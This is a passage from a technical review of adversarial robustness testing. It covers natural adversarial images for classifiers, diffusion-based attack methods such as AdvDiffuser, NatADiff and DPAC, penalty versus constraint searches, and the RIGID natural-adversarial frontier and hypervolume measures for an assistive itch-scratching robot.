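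The photographs in ImageNet-A are real and a person checked each label, so every mistake a classifier makes on them is a genuine failure. But the score does not measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the easy pictures. They used ResNet-50 to filter them out, which partly explains that network's low score. The failures of DeiT-base and other designs are more informative because those networks were not used to choose the pictures.

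A real photograph can still be unnatural relative to a particular reference set. Hendrycks and colleagues compared image collections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which fits a Gaussian to a network's internal responses to each collection and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. The FID was 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50.40 between the validation set and ImageNet-A. A tester who used ordinary ImageNet photographs as the reference set would therefore rate ImageNet-A as unnatural, even though its photographs are unaltered.

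### Searching inside a generator

Zhao and colleagues searched among the pictures that their generator $G$ can make from a list of numbers $z$. They trained it against a discriminator, and they trained the inverter $I$, which recovers the list from a picture, so that $G(I(x))$ comes out close to the original picture $x$. For a classifier $f$, the search looks for

$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\underset{\tilde z}{\arg\min}\;\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

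The basic algorithm works outwards from the original:

1. Convert the picture into its list, $z'=I(x)$, and set the radius $r$ to zero.
2. Draw $N$ random steps with lengths between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$, add each one to $z'$, and generate the pictures.
3. Classify the pictures. If no label has changed, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the picture whose list is closest to $z'$.

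This procedure needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works on systems without gradients. But it is slow. For images, Zhao and colleagues used $N=5{,}000$ and $\Delta r=0.01$. At those settings, finding a failure at a distance of 1.61, the average for one of their digit classifiers, requires generating about 800,000 images. A second version, which starts with a wide radius and shrinks it each time it finds a failure, was about four times as fast.

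The generator limits the search to pictures that could occur. Suppose all real pictures lie along a winding curve in the space of possible pictures. The nearest point to a given picture where the classifier's output changes may lie off the curve. A good generator produces only pictures near the curve, so the search has to follow the curve to the nearest failure that could be real.

However, the same curve passes through pictures of every category, so a small step along it can also change the right answer. Suppose one number in the list controls the ratio of a building's height to its width, and people switch from "church" to "tower" at a ratio of 3, but the classifier switches at 3.2. A search that starts from a church at 2.9 will report its first failure at 3.2, where "tower" is the right answer. The classifier's real mistakes lie between 3 and 3.2, where it still answers "church". The search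 misses them because it only looks for a changed answer, and for the same reason it would report a perfect classifier's correct answers as failures.

Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this problem. When their search changed a classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", it had sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. They acknowledge that the method relies on small steps preserving the category and that larger steps sometimes changed it. In a small pilot study with sentences, readers judged the altered sentences similar to the originals in 81% of responses when the target classifier was 70% accurate, and in 58% when it was 89% accurate. The distance searched was still useful for comparing classifiers, since more accurate ones generally required larger changes. But a person has to check the right answer for each result before a tester can count it as a failure.

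### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Such a model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. After each step, a tester can slightly change the unfinished picture to make the policy more likely to fail, and the remaining steps tend to remove changes that look out of place.

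Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, used this process to alter existing photographs. At each step the diffusion model first removes some noise. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the program changes the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The change cannot exceed $\epsilon_t=s\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the noise level at step $t$ and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. The limit tightens as the picture becomes clearer. The program then blends the result $\hat x_{t-1}$ with the original photograph, to which it has added a matching amount of noise:

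$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\hat x_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $m$ is close to 1 on the main object and close to 0 in the background, so most of the change goes into the background. To make the mask, the program finds the parts of the photograph that the classifier relies on for the correct category. If the classifier relies on the wrong part, the mask will protect that part.

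Chen and colleagues tested AdvDiffuser on a network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The network kept 38.1% accuracy under the best known attack with a standard limit on the size of the changes, but only 0.5% under AdvDiffuser. The pictures AdvDiffuser altered had an average structural similarity of 0.97 to the originals.

Such high similarity may mean that the search has only found another nearly invisible pixel pattern. Collins and colleagues raise this concern about AdvDiff, a related method that adds the classifier's gradient directly to the denoising steps. The diffusion model keeps the picture close to natural images, and many of the images that the classifier gets wrong are very close to natural ones, so adding a tiny pattern is the easiest way to fool the classifier while keeping the picture natural. In their comparison, pictures made with and without the gradient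 were almost identical.

Their own method, NatADiff, imitates a cause of real errors. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed that networks often rely on surroundings, for instance by associating snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. NatADiff therefore adds features of the wrong category to the picture. To get a burger that a classifier calls a banana, it asks the diffusion model partly for a burger and partly for "banana and burger". At each step, it estimates the noise to remove as

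$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{burger}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{banana and burger}}$$

where $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the model's estimate without a prompt, and each $v$ is the difference that a prompt makes to that estimate. The numbers $\omega$ and $\rho$ set how strongly the prompts count, and $\mu$, initially 0.2, sets the balance between them. A further term pushes the picture towards the classifier's "banana" answer. To calculate it, the program averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, because a fine pixel pattern rarely survives cropping or rotation. At some steps it also puts noise back and removes it again, which gives the model a chance to correct a bad turn. If the finished picture doesn't fool the classifier, the program increases $\mu$ and the push and starts again.

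Collins and colleagues generated pictures to fool ResNet-50 into choosing a wrong category, which was either random or the one whose name was closest in meaning to the right one. They then showed the pictures to nine classifiers, including ResNet-50.

| Pictures | Average error rate | FID to ordinary ImageNet | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, similar category | 45.7% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
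| NatADiff, similar category | 68.2% | 51.4 | 95.9 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random category | 39.0% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| NatADiff, random category | 56.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |

The higher error rates suggest that NatADiff finds weaknesses that many networks share. It is less clear how closely its pictures resemble real errors. Its pictures were no closer to ImageNet-A than unaltered photographs when it used similar categories. With random categories they were much closer, but also further from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and Collins and colleagues report lower image quality. These distances are rough, since even the unaltered photographs appear further from ordinary ImageNet than most of the generated pictures.

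The error rates may also count some correct answers as errors. If a prompt names both a banana and a burger, the picture may contain both, so "banana" is not clearly wrong. The graduate students removed such pictures from ImageNet-A by hand. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a similar problem when a program steers the picture towards the classifier's second choice, because this can change what the picture shows. Its alternative slightly changes the numerical form of the original prompt, and produced better pictures with comparable success.

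### The cost of steering

Stronger steering causes more failures but eventually ruins the picture. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, express the cost as a KL divergence. Let $P^0$ be the distribution of complete denoising runs without steering, $P^u$ the distribution with steering, and $u_t$ the nudge at time $t$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^u\|P^0)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt$$

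The right-hand side is the total steering energy. The divergence between the finished pictures cannot exceed it, so limiting the energy also limits how far the pictures can move, on average, from what the model would normally produce.

Lee and colleagues also split each nudge into a part that changes the picture's probability density and a sideways part that leaves it roughly the same, and they keep only the sideways part. For example, if the nudge is (3, 4) and the density rises fastest along the second axis, they keep (3, 0). They then rescale this part so that a separate setting controls its size.

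They also argue that the sideways part uses the least energy for a given effect on the classifier, but this is true only in comparison with other sideways nudges. In the example, the classifier's response is roughly the dot product of the nudge with (3, 4), which is 9 for the sideways nudge. The full nudge, scaled down to (1.08, 1.44), has the same effect with a squared length of 3.24 instead of 9. The reason to steer sideways is that it may disturb the finished pictures less, even when it uses more energy.

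The experiments give it some support. At high steering strength, AdvDiff's pictures had an FID of 69.37, against 44.89 for DPAC. At each method's best setting, the scores were almost equal, at 34.66 for AdvDiff and 33.90 for DPAC, though DPAC used a third of the steering strength. DPAC's main benefit is that picture quality falls less sharply at high steering strength.

All these limits are relative to the diffusion model, so they are useful only if the model stays fixed. *TRAIL* (2025) updates the model's weights during the search to suit the attacker's goal. It argues that images that follow the natural distribution exactly make weaker attacks. Security testers may accept changes to the weights, but in a reliability test these changes move the reference distribution towards the failures that the test is supposed to judge.

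### Penalties, constraints and repairs

A tester without a suitable generator can search more freely and deal with implausible cases as they appear. Suppose a program renders pictures of a chair to test a classifier, and the search can put the chair anywhere in a room. A chair can't float, so the gap between its legs and the floor should be zero. With a penalty, the search maximises

$$\text{damage}-\lambda\times\text{gap}$$

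where damage is the number of percentage points by which confidence in the right answer falls, the gap is in centimetres, and $\lambda$ is the trade-off weight.

| Picture | Damage | Gap | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair partly behind a table | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Chair lying on its side | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Chair floating upright | 90 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

At a weight of 1, the search picks the floating chair, which is physically impossible. At a weight of 3, it picks the chair on its side. But if another chair floats only 10 cm above the floor and does as much damage as the first floating chair, it scores 60 at a weight of 3, and the search picks an impossible case again. An impossible case wins whenever its damage exceeds that of the most damaging physically possible case by more than $\lambda$ times the gap. To rule out every gap of 1 cm or more in this example,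 the tester would need a weight above 60, and smaller gaps could require a larger one.

With a hard constraint, the search rejects any picture with a gap between the chair and the floor before it compares damage, so it never selects a floating chair, however much damage the picture does. But a rejection doesn't indicate which way to move the chair, whereas a penalty falls as the chair gets closer to the floor. If most random positions are impossible, the search may spend nearly all its time on rejected pictures.

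The tester can avoid those rejections by limiting what the search may change. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes attacks that change only a picture's colours. But a search with narrow limits misses other failures. In Collins and colleagues' tests against ResNet-50, a colour attack called NCF produced an average error rate of 35.0%, about half that of NatADiff with similar categories.

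A repair turns an impossible case into the nearest possible one. The program lowers the floating chair to the floor, then must run the classifier again because the gap may have caused the failure. If confidence now falls by only 5 points, the failure has disappeared. A repair is as strict as a hard constraint if the repaired case always satisfies the rule. AdvDiffuser makes this kind of repair when a pixel change exceeds the limit, moving the picture back to the nearest point within the limit. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which a diffusion model pulls the picture back towards natural images after each pixel change. This repair is looser because making the picture look more natural doesn't ensure that the right answer stays the same.

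Hard constraints and repairs suit validity, which is a yes-or-no condition. Naturalness is a matter of degree, so it is better suited to a penalty, which He and colleagues use in RIGID. Zhao and colleagues instead make failure the hard constraint and minimise distance from the original. Their search therefore continues until the classifier's output changes, even if the result no longer resembles the original.

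### Rare cases that the data omit

A search confined to a dataset or generator can't find cases that are missing from it. Hendrycks and colleagues needed large photo-sharing sites because their first filter would have removed every picture in some categories of ImageNet's original test set. If a certain kind of dragonfly picture makes up one in a thousand photographs, a set of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including one.

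A generator can produce new combinations of what it has learned, but it may never have learned the rare cases. Zhao and colleagues cite doubts about whether generators like theirs learn the whole distribution of their training data. If the generator can't produce a dragonfly at an unusual angle, searching over its inputs won't find one.

The steering formula implies that if a diffusion model produces a case with probability $p$, steering every run to produce it takes at least $\log(1/p)$ of energy. That is 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand case and 13.8 for one in a million. A tester who limits the energy to 10 to keep the pictures natural therefore can't reliably produce the rarer case, even if it occurs in the real world. If a case has zero probability under the model, no finite amount of energy is enough.

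The cases the generator can't produce may also be the ones most likely to cause failures. If the generator and the tested system learned from similar data, situations missing from the generator's training data are probably missing from the system's too, so the system wasn't trained to handle them.

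## How is the frontier defined and computed?

A search that weighs damage against naturalness returns one test case for each trade-off weight, so a tester can trace a frontier by repeating the search with different weights. RIGID does this for simulated people. Below, $\pi_H$ is the reference policy, the simulated person whom the robot learned to assist. The search trains an adversarial policy $\pi$ to take that person's place and keeps the robot's policy $\pi_R$ fixed.

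### From a limit to a price

He and colleagues start with a limit, as in the standard tests of image classifiers. The search should make the robot's reward as low as possible while the divergence $D_f$ between the adversarial and reference policies stays within $\delta$:

$$\min_{\pi}\;R(\pi_R,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)\le\delta$$

Since nobody knows a sensible $\delta$ for human movement, they replace the limit with a price. Each unit of divergence above $\delta$ costs the search $\lambda$, and each unit below it earns the same amount:

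$$\max_{\pi}\;\big[-R(\pi_R,\pi)-\lambda\,D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)+\lambda\delta\big]$$

The last term is the same for every $\pi$, so it can't affect which policy wins. Dropping it leaves a problem without $\delta$:

$$\pi_\lambda=\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\;\big[-R(\pi_R,\pi)-\lambda\,D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)\big]$$

Any solution to this problem also solves the original one for some limit. Suppose that at $\lambda=100$ the best policy has a divergence of 0.3 and leaves the robot with a reward of −900. Its score is 900 − 100 × 0.3 = 870. A policy with a divergence of 0.3 or less and an even lower reward would score more than 870, so no such policy exists. The best policy at $\lambda=100$ is therefore also the most damaging policy within a limit of 0.3, although the tester only learns that limit after the search. The converse can fail, because the most damaging policy within a given limit may not have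 the best score for any $\lambda$.

At $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty for divergence, and the search only minimizes the reward. He and colleagues describe one such run on their project page, in which the simulated person learned to hide the arm so that the robot couldn't reach the itch. They consider this failure acceptable because ordinary users are unlikely to behave this way and safety measures could prevent it. When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty for almost any departure from the reference person outweighs the reduction in reward, so the adversarial policy imitates that person and the robot does well. He and colleagues advise testing both extremes before computing a frontier. If the search can't produce a damaging policy at $\lambda=0$ or a natural one at a very large $\lambda$, the training isn't working.

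The size of $\lambda$ means little by itself because $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between reward and divergence. If every reward is multiplied by ten, $\lambda$ must also be multiplied by ten to produce the same policy.

### Training one adversarial policy

The search estimates the divergence with a discriminator. He and colleagues adapted generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that trains a policy to produce motions that a discriminator can't tell from recorded ones. RIGID adds the aim of lowering the robot's reward. For each value of $\lambda$, it repeats three steps:

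1. The adversarial policy controls the simulated person for 4,800 time steps, or 48 rollouts of 100 steps.
2. The program updates the policy to increase the weighted score, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small.
3. The discriminator takes one gradient step towards separating the new motions from the reference motions.

After 120 repetitions, the policy has trained for 576,000 time steps. The policy and the discriminator have to learn together. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the policy could settle on strange motions that the discriminator accepts. If the discriminator learned much faster than the policy, it might separate the two kinds of motion so easily that its scores gave the policy little guidance.

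He and colleagues chose a least-squares discriminator, which gives the generator better guidance. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced this design for generating images. The usual logistic loss is nearly flat for a generated picture on the "real" side of the discriminator's boundary, even if the picture is far from the real data. The squared loss keeps growing with distance from its target, so the generator still receives a training signal.

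During training, the researchers added noise to the discriminator's observations and gradually reduced it. They scaled the noise separately for each joint because joints move at different rates. They also weighted errors on reference motions four times as heavily as errors on adversarial ones, to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the adversarial motions.

The discriminator evaluates each moment separately, so it can detect a strange posture or speed but not an ordinary posture at an odd point in the task. As a result, the search finds mainly failures that depend on the current state and may miss subtler failures of timing, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

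### The two plotted scores

Each trained policy becomes one point on the plot. Its horizontal position is its naturalness, the share of its motions that the discriminator classifies as reference motions. Its vertical position is the damage, which He and colleagues calculate by rescaling the robot's reward:

$$\text{damage}=\min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{-R-200}{1200}\Big)\Big)$$

A reward of −200 or better gives a damage score of 0, a reward of −800 gives 0.5, and a reward of −1,400 or worse gives 1. The researchers chose this range by performing natural and deliberately disruptive movements themselves in virtual reality. Because the score stops at 1, a policy that brings the reward down to −1,400 looks as damaging on the plot as one that brings it down to −3,000.

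### Choosing the weights

The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* explains that evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points on a frontier. In RIGID, naturalness often stays about the same over a wide range of $\lambda$, then rises suddenly when the adversarial policy switches to a different kind of behaviour. Most runs on a uniform grid of $\lambda$ values would therefore produce near-duplicates.

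RIGID therefore starts with a coarse grid of weights and refines it. It trains a policy at each weight, finds the interval in which naturalness rises most, and places the next round's weights there. He et al. searched between 0.00001 and 10 with six weights per round. If the weights are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and include both ends, the first six are about 0.00001, 0.00016, 0.0025, 0.04, 0.63 and 10. If naturalness rises most between 0.0025 and 0.04, the second round's weights are about 1.7 times apart instead of 16 times.

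Training is noisy, so naturalness sometimes falls when $\lambda$ rises. To avoid reacting to a single bad run, the algorithm compares the lowest naturalness among several neighbouring weights with the highest among the next few. The two weights it selects don't have to be adjacent.

He and colleagues ran three rounds with three random seeds, so each curve required 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 training runs. Each run took 12 CPU core hours, for a total of 648 core hours per curve. The three seeds can run at the same time, but each round has to wait for the previous one. With 18 cores and one run per core, a curve would take about a day and a half.

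Each frontier is specific to one robot policy, so a developer who retrains the robot has to compute a new one. Each search might take less computation if it started from an existing adversarial policy instead of training one from scratch, as He and colleagues suggest. They also warn that RIGID won't work where policy learning is difficult, for instance when the environment rarely gives a reward.

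### Checking the printed formulas

He and colleagues print the discriminator's loss with an exponential around the reference term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[(D(\tau)-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_H}\big[\exp\{D(\tau)+1\}^2\big]$$

The exponential in the paper's printed loss is almost certainly a misprint. The least-squares loss of Mao and colleagues has no exponential. In the appendix, the exponential appears on the other term in one formula and disappears partway through the derivation, and the formula for the ideal discriminator is correct only without it.

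If the exponential were real, it would change which motions count as natural. A motion counts as natural if its score is below 0. The table shows the ideal score of a motion that is equally common under the reference and adversarial policies, and how overrepresented a motion can be under the adversarial policy before it stops counting as natural. The exponential has two rows because the printed notation is ambiguous.

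| Loss | Score of an equally common motion | Counts as natural up to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard least squares | 0 | 1 times as common |
| Exponential of the square | −0.26 | 2.7 times |
| Square of the exponential | −0.73 | 7.4 times |
| Standard, with the 4:1 weights | −0.6 | 4 times |

The last row is probably closest to what He and colleagues ran. If a motion has density $p$ in the reference data and $q$ under the adversarial policy, the 4:1 weights change its ideal score from $(q-p)/(q+p)$ to

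$$D^*=\frac{q-4p}{q+4p}$$

The weights help because a perfect imitation of the reference person scores −0.6 on every motion and so counts as fully natural. With equal weights, it would score exactly 0, on the border between natural and unnatural. But the weights also make the measure lenient, since a twitch that the adversarial policy makes three times as often as the reference person still counts as natural.

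The divergence also needs correcting. The appendix, which follows Mao and colleagues, derives $\chi^2_{\text{Pearson}}(\pi_H+\pi\,\|\,2\pi)$ instead of the plain chi-squared divergence in the main text. Both arguments sum to 2, so they aren't probability distributions. Halving them gives the divergence between $\pi$ and an even mixture of the two policies, and this divergence can't exceed 1.

Because of this bound, the penalty on even the strangest policy is at most $\lambda$, so that policy scores higher than an exact imitation of the reference person whenever it lowers the robot's reward by more than $\lambda$ relative to the imitation. The floating chair could also score higher by doing enough damage. The plain chi-squared divergence has no such limit, but it is harder to train with. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) studied the same two divergences in imitation learning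 and found that the unbounded one also makes the learned rewards unbounded, which destabilises training.

Another difficulty is that the penalty, as He et al. print it, ignores the sign of the score. It is the average of $D(\tau)^2$ over the adversarial policy's motions, so a score of −0.6 is penalised as much as +0.6. With the 4:1 weights, a perfect imitation would receive a penalty of 0.36. A policy that performed only a quarter of the reference motions, each four times as often, would score 0 on all of them and receive no penalty. If the code follows the printed formula, a large $\lambda$ therefore favours a person with a narrow range of ordinary movements over a faithful copy of the reference person.

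### A different discriminator at every weight

RIGID trains a new discriminator for each value of $\lambda$, so the naturalness scores along a curve come from different discriminators. Suppose the reference person leans forward 5% of the time. An adversarial policy trained at a low weight leans forward 40% of the time, eight times as often. With the 4:1 weights, its ideal discriminator gives the lean a score of (8 − 4)/(8 + 4) = 0.33, which means unnatural. A policy trained at a higher weight leans forward 10% of the time, and its ideal discriminator gives the same lean a score of −0.33, which means natural.

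Part of this difference is justified, since a person who leans forward almost half the time behaves more oddly than one who leans forward occasionally. But real discriminators also differ by chance and in how well they were trained. One that has learned little may accept nearly everything, which would move its policy to the right on the plot.

He and colleagues examined three discriminators, each trained with a different weight $\lambda$. All three classified the reference data correctly, but their accuracy on the adversarial motions varied with $\lambda$. They write that the motions become more adversarial as $\lambda$ rises, which contradicts their main definition, where a larger $\lambda$ makes the motions more natural.

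A tester could make the scores more comparable by training one more discriminator after the search, on reference motions and a pooled sample from all 54 policies, and using it to rescore every policy. This would take little compute because no policy has to be retrained. The scores would then share one standard, although that standard would still depend on which policies the search produced.

### What a weighted sum misses

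A better discriminator wouldn't solve every problem, because a weighted search can skip part of the frontier even when it measures everything perfectly. Suppose only three adversarial policies are possible:

| Policy | Naturalness | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

No policy here dominates another, so all three belong on the frontier. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the search maximise damage plus $\lambda$ times naturalness. B beats A if

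$$0.4+0.5\lambda>0.1+0.9\lambda$$

which means that $\lambda$ has to be below 0.75. B beats C if

$$0.4+0.5\lambda>0.9+0.2\lambda$$

which requires a $\lambda$ above 1.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the search never selects B. It selects C at weights below about 1.14 and A at weights above that.

On a plot, B lies in a dent below the straight line from A to C. Optimisation researchers call such a point *unsupported*, as *ParetoChat* (2026) explains in its appendix. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the condition that rules out dents: the achievable points, together with all points worse than them, must form a convex set. A collection of trained neural networks isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. RIGID applies its penalty to divergence instead of the plotted naturalness, so dents in its search may not match dents in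 the plot, but the same limitation applies.

It also affects RIGID's refinement step. In the example, the first round finds C at low weights and A at high ones. Because naturalness jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, the algorithm next tries weights between those on either side of the jump, but every new run returns A or C. If such a dent caused the largest jump in a real search, the second and third rounds would use 36 of the 54 runs on a gap that no weight can fill. In practice, some runs might fill it by accident, since PPO often stops short of the best policy and may stop at one like B.

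The problem also appears in reinforcement learning. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested weighted sums in small environments whose true frontiers were known. A search with 11 weight settings failed to recover the parts of the frontier that curve inward, while Pareto Q-learning, which tracks sets of non-dominated outcomes during training, found most of the frontier.

One remedy is to return to a minimum naturalness. If the tester requires at least 0.4 and then maximises damage, C is excluded and B beats A. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that this method reaches dented parts of a frontier but takes more computation. The limit could also be combined with RIGID's refinement. *Adaptive weighted sum method for multiobjective optimization* describes a search that first uses ordinary weights to find a rough frontier quickly, then refines each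 part with additional constraints.

Another option is to change how the search combines the two scores. The Chebyshev method minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls from an ideal point. With an ideal of 0.9 on both scores and equal weights, A's larger shortfall is 0.8, B's is 0.5 and C's is 0.7, so the method selects B. But the tester has to know the ideal point or estimate it during training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) used a running estimate. Its most reliable results on heavily dented frontiers came from a smoothed version of the method. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, the ordinary Chebyshev search lost some solutions it had already found, so the method doesn't guarantee a complete frontier.

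### Mixing two policies

A tester can also beat B without finding any new policy. Suppose a coin toss before each rollout decides whether A or C controls the simulated person. If the same discriminator scores all the motions, the average naturalness is 0.55 and the average damage is 0.5, so the mixture dominates B. To match B's naturalness of 0.5 exactly, the tester uses A in three rollouts out of seven and C in the other four. The damage is then

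$$\tfrac37\times0.1+\tfrac47\times0.9\approx0.56$$

against 0.4 for B. By changing the proportions, the tester can reach any point on the line from A to C.

In theory, the frontier has no dents if policies may act at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses the result that the set of average rewards such policies can achieve is convex, so weighted sums can reach the whole frontier. This also holds when one objective is a divergence, which isn't an average reward, because the divergence of a mixture is never greater than the average divergence of its parts. RIGID's weighted sum could therefore reach the whole frontier if RIGID could search every possible random policy and always find the best one.

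RIGID searches only part of that set, because it trains a separate network for each weight and doesn't choose at random between finished networks. Each network chooses its actions with some randomness, but small variations at every step don't make it behave like A for one whole rollout and like C for the next. A tester who wants the mixtures has to create them afterwards, which takes no extra training.

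Even then, the mixture can't replace B. It describes a patient who moves almost normally in some sessions and very strangely in others, so the naturalness is moderate only on average. B may be a different movement, such as a slump that is somewhat unusual every time and regularly confuses the robot. A developer has to see that failure to fix it, and a mixture of A and C never includes it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes more generally that weighted sums can't always express what a user wants. For example, a hospital might want every failure above a certain level of naturalness, including those that a mixture dominates.

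### The area under the frontier

To compare robots, He and colleagues connect the outermost points on the plot and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area generally means a more robust robot. The best possible curve drops sharply, because only very unnatural behaviour does any damage.

The result depends on how the tester draws the curve. A straight line from C to A covers a naturalness range of 0.7 at an average damage of 0.5, which gives an area of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A line that also passes through B gives

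$$0.3\times\frac{0.9+0.4}{2}+0.4\times\frac{0.4+0.1}{2}=0.295$$

The tester has found another failure, but the lower area makes the robot look more robust. The area fell because the first line put the damage at B's level of naturalness at about 0.56, while the measured damage is 0.4. If the tester allows mixtures, the straight line is correct and the area should stay at 0.35.

A third method counts only the region that the known policies dominate, meaning all combinations of naturalness and damage that at least one of them matches or exceeds. Starting from the origin, this region is a staircase:

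$$0.2\times0.9+0.3\times0.4+0.4\times0.1=0.34$$

| Method | A and C only | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, naturalness 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.295 |
| Dominated region, from the origin | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The two rows aren't directly comparable, because the dominated region also includes naturalness between 0 and 0.2. But B affects them in opposite ways. The dominated region never shrinks when the tester finds another policy. Optimisation researchers call its size the *hypervolume*, and *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* recommends it because it respects dominance, so a better set of solutions never gets a worse value. The hypervolume is the safer choice for comparing robots, although it doesn't count damage that the search hasn't yet found.

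Under all three methods, a poor search makes a robot look more robust than it is. If the tester had missed C, the dominated region would have an area of only 0.24. Two robots' areas are therefore comparable only if their searches were equally thorough. The scales must also match. If He and colleagues had assigned a damage of 1 to a reward of −2,000, a policy that held the robot to −1,400 would have scored 0.67 instead of 1, and the area would have shrunk even though the robot was the same.

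### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, developed a similar summary for image classifiers, with the size of the change in place of naturalness. For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, they measure the margin by which the classifier's confidence in $y$ exceeds its confidence in any other category, and count a negative margin as 0. At each size $z$, an attack looks for the change $\delta$ that makes this margin smallest:

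$$F(z)=\min_{\|\delta\|=z}\;\max\Big(0,\;f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq y}f_i(x+\delta)\Big)$$

The *adversarial hypervolume* is the area under this curve up to the largest permitted size $\epsilon$. Guo and colleagues approximate it by averaging the margin at $N$ evenly spaced sizes:

$$\text{AH}\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F\Big(\frac{i\epsilon}{N}\Big)$$

They used 10 sizes and found that more made little difference. A higher value means a more robust classifier, because the curve records how much confidence in the correct class remains after the attack. He and colleagues' area has the opposite meaning because it measures the damage the attack does. Each point comes from a search with its own limit, so dents in the frontier cause no problem. Running a separate search for each point is practical because an attack on a picture needs only a few gradient steps, whereas each of RIGID's points needs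 a newly trained policy.

The usual measure, robust accuracy, is the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right when attacked at the full limit. It ignores everything that happens at smaller sizes. Suppose the margins of two classifiers on one picture, at a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the limit, are as follows:

| Classifier | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | Full limit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
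| First | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The second classifier scores higher on robust accuracy because it is the only one still right at the full limit, but the first scores higher on adversarial hypervolume because it is more confident at smaller sizes.

Guo and colleagues found such reversals on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Under attacks that cap the change to each pixel value, a network from earlier research had a robust accuracy of 57.71% and a hypervolume of 0.364. A network of the same design trained with their method had a lower robust accuracy of 54.70% but a higher hypervolume of 0.462.

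A higher hypervolume can also be misleading. When Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic pictures from their training data, robust accuracy fell to 40.84%, but the hypervolume rose to 0.563. They suggest that the network had become overconfident, which increases the margin on pictures it gets right without adding a penalty for those it gets wrong. They recommend reporting both robust accuracy and hypervolume.

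Because it depends on size, the measure also leaves out any ordinary change larger than $\epsilon$, such as the fading of a traffic sign.

### Different failures, same area

Suppose one robot's only failure has a naturalness of 0.3 and a damage of 0.9, and another's has a naturalness of 0.9 and a damage of 0.3. Both dominated regions have an area of 0.27. The first robot may injure someone who behaves very strangely, and the second does its job somewhat badly with nearly ordinary patients. These problems need different repairs, and a hospital might accept one robot but not the other. He et al. warn that a robot with a low area may still become unsafe with a few unusual people, so they advise testers to look at the whole curve.

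Averaging over test cases also hides how much the results vary. The hypervolume of 0.462 for Guo and colleagues' network is a mean over the test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.381, so the network is very robust on some pictures and barely robust on others. The area under a natural-adversarial frontier likewise doesn't show whether a robot has one dangerous weakness or twenty, because failures with the same two scores occupy the same point on the plot.

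## What did the frontier show about an assistive robot?

He and colleagues tested their method on robots that scratch an itch in Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for caregiving tasks. The robots almost never failed with the simulated person they had trained with, but the method found many failures at moderate levels of naturalness.

### The robot and its simulated patient

In the original task, the itch could be anywhere on the person's right arm. He and colleagues allowed only two spots, the middle of the forearm and the middle of the upper arm, to focus on robustness. They also changed the reward, because the original did too little to discourage the robot from swinging its arm and hitting the person. The robot succeeds if it makes meaningful contact with the itch for 25 of the 100 time steps.

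The researchers created the patient by training a person policy and a robot policy together for about 7.7 million time steps, without using recordings of people. Both policies earned reward when the robot scratched the itch. The researchers then froze the person policy and trained a new robot to assist it, with the first robot as the teacher. They call this baseline "vanilla RL" (ordinary reinforcement learning), although its training loss weighted copying the teacher ten times as heavily as earning reward.

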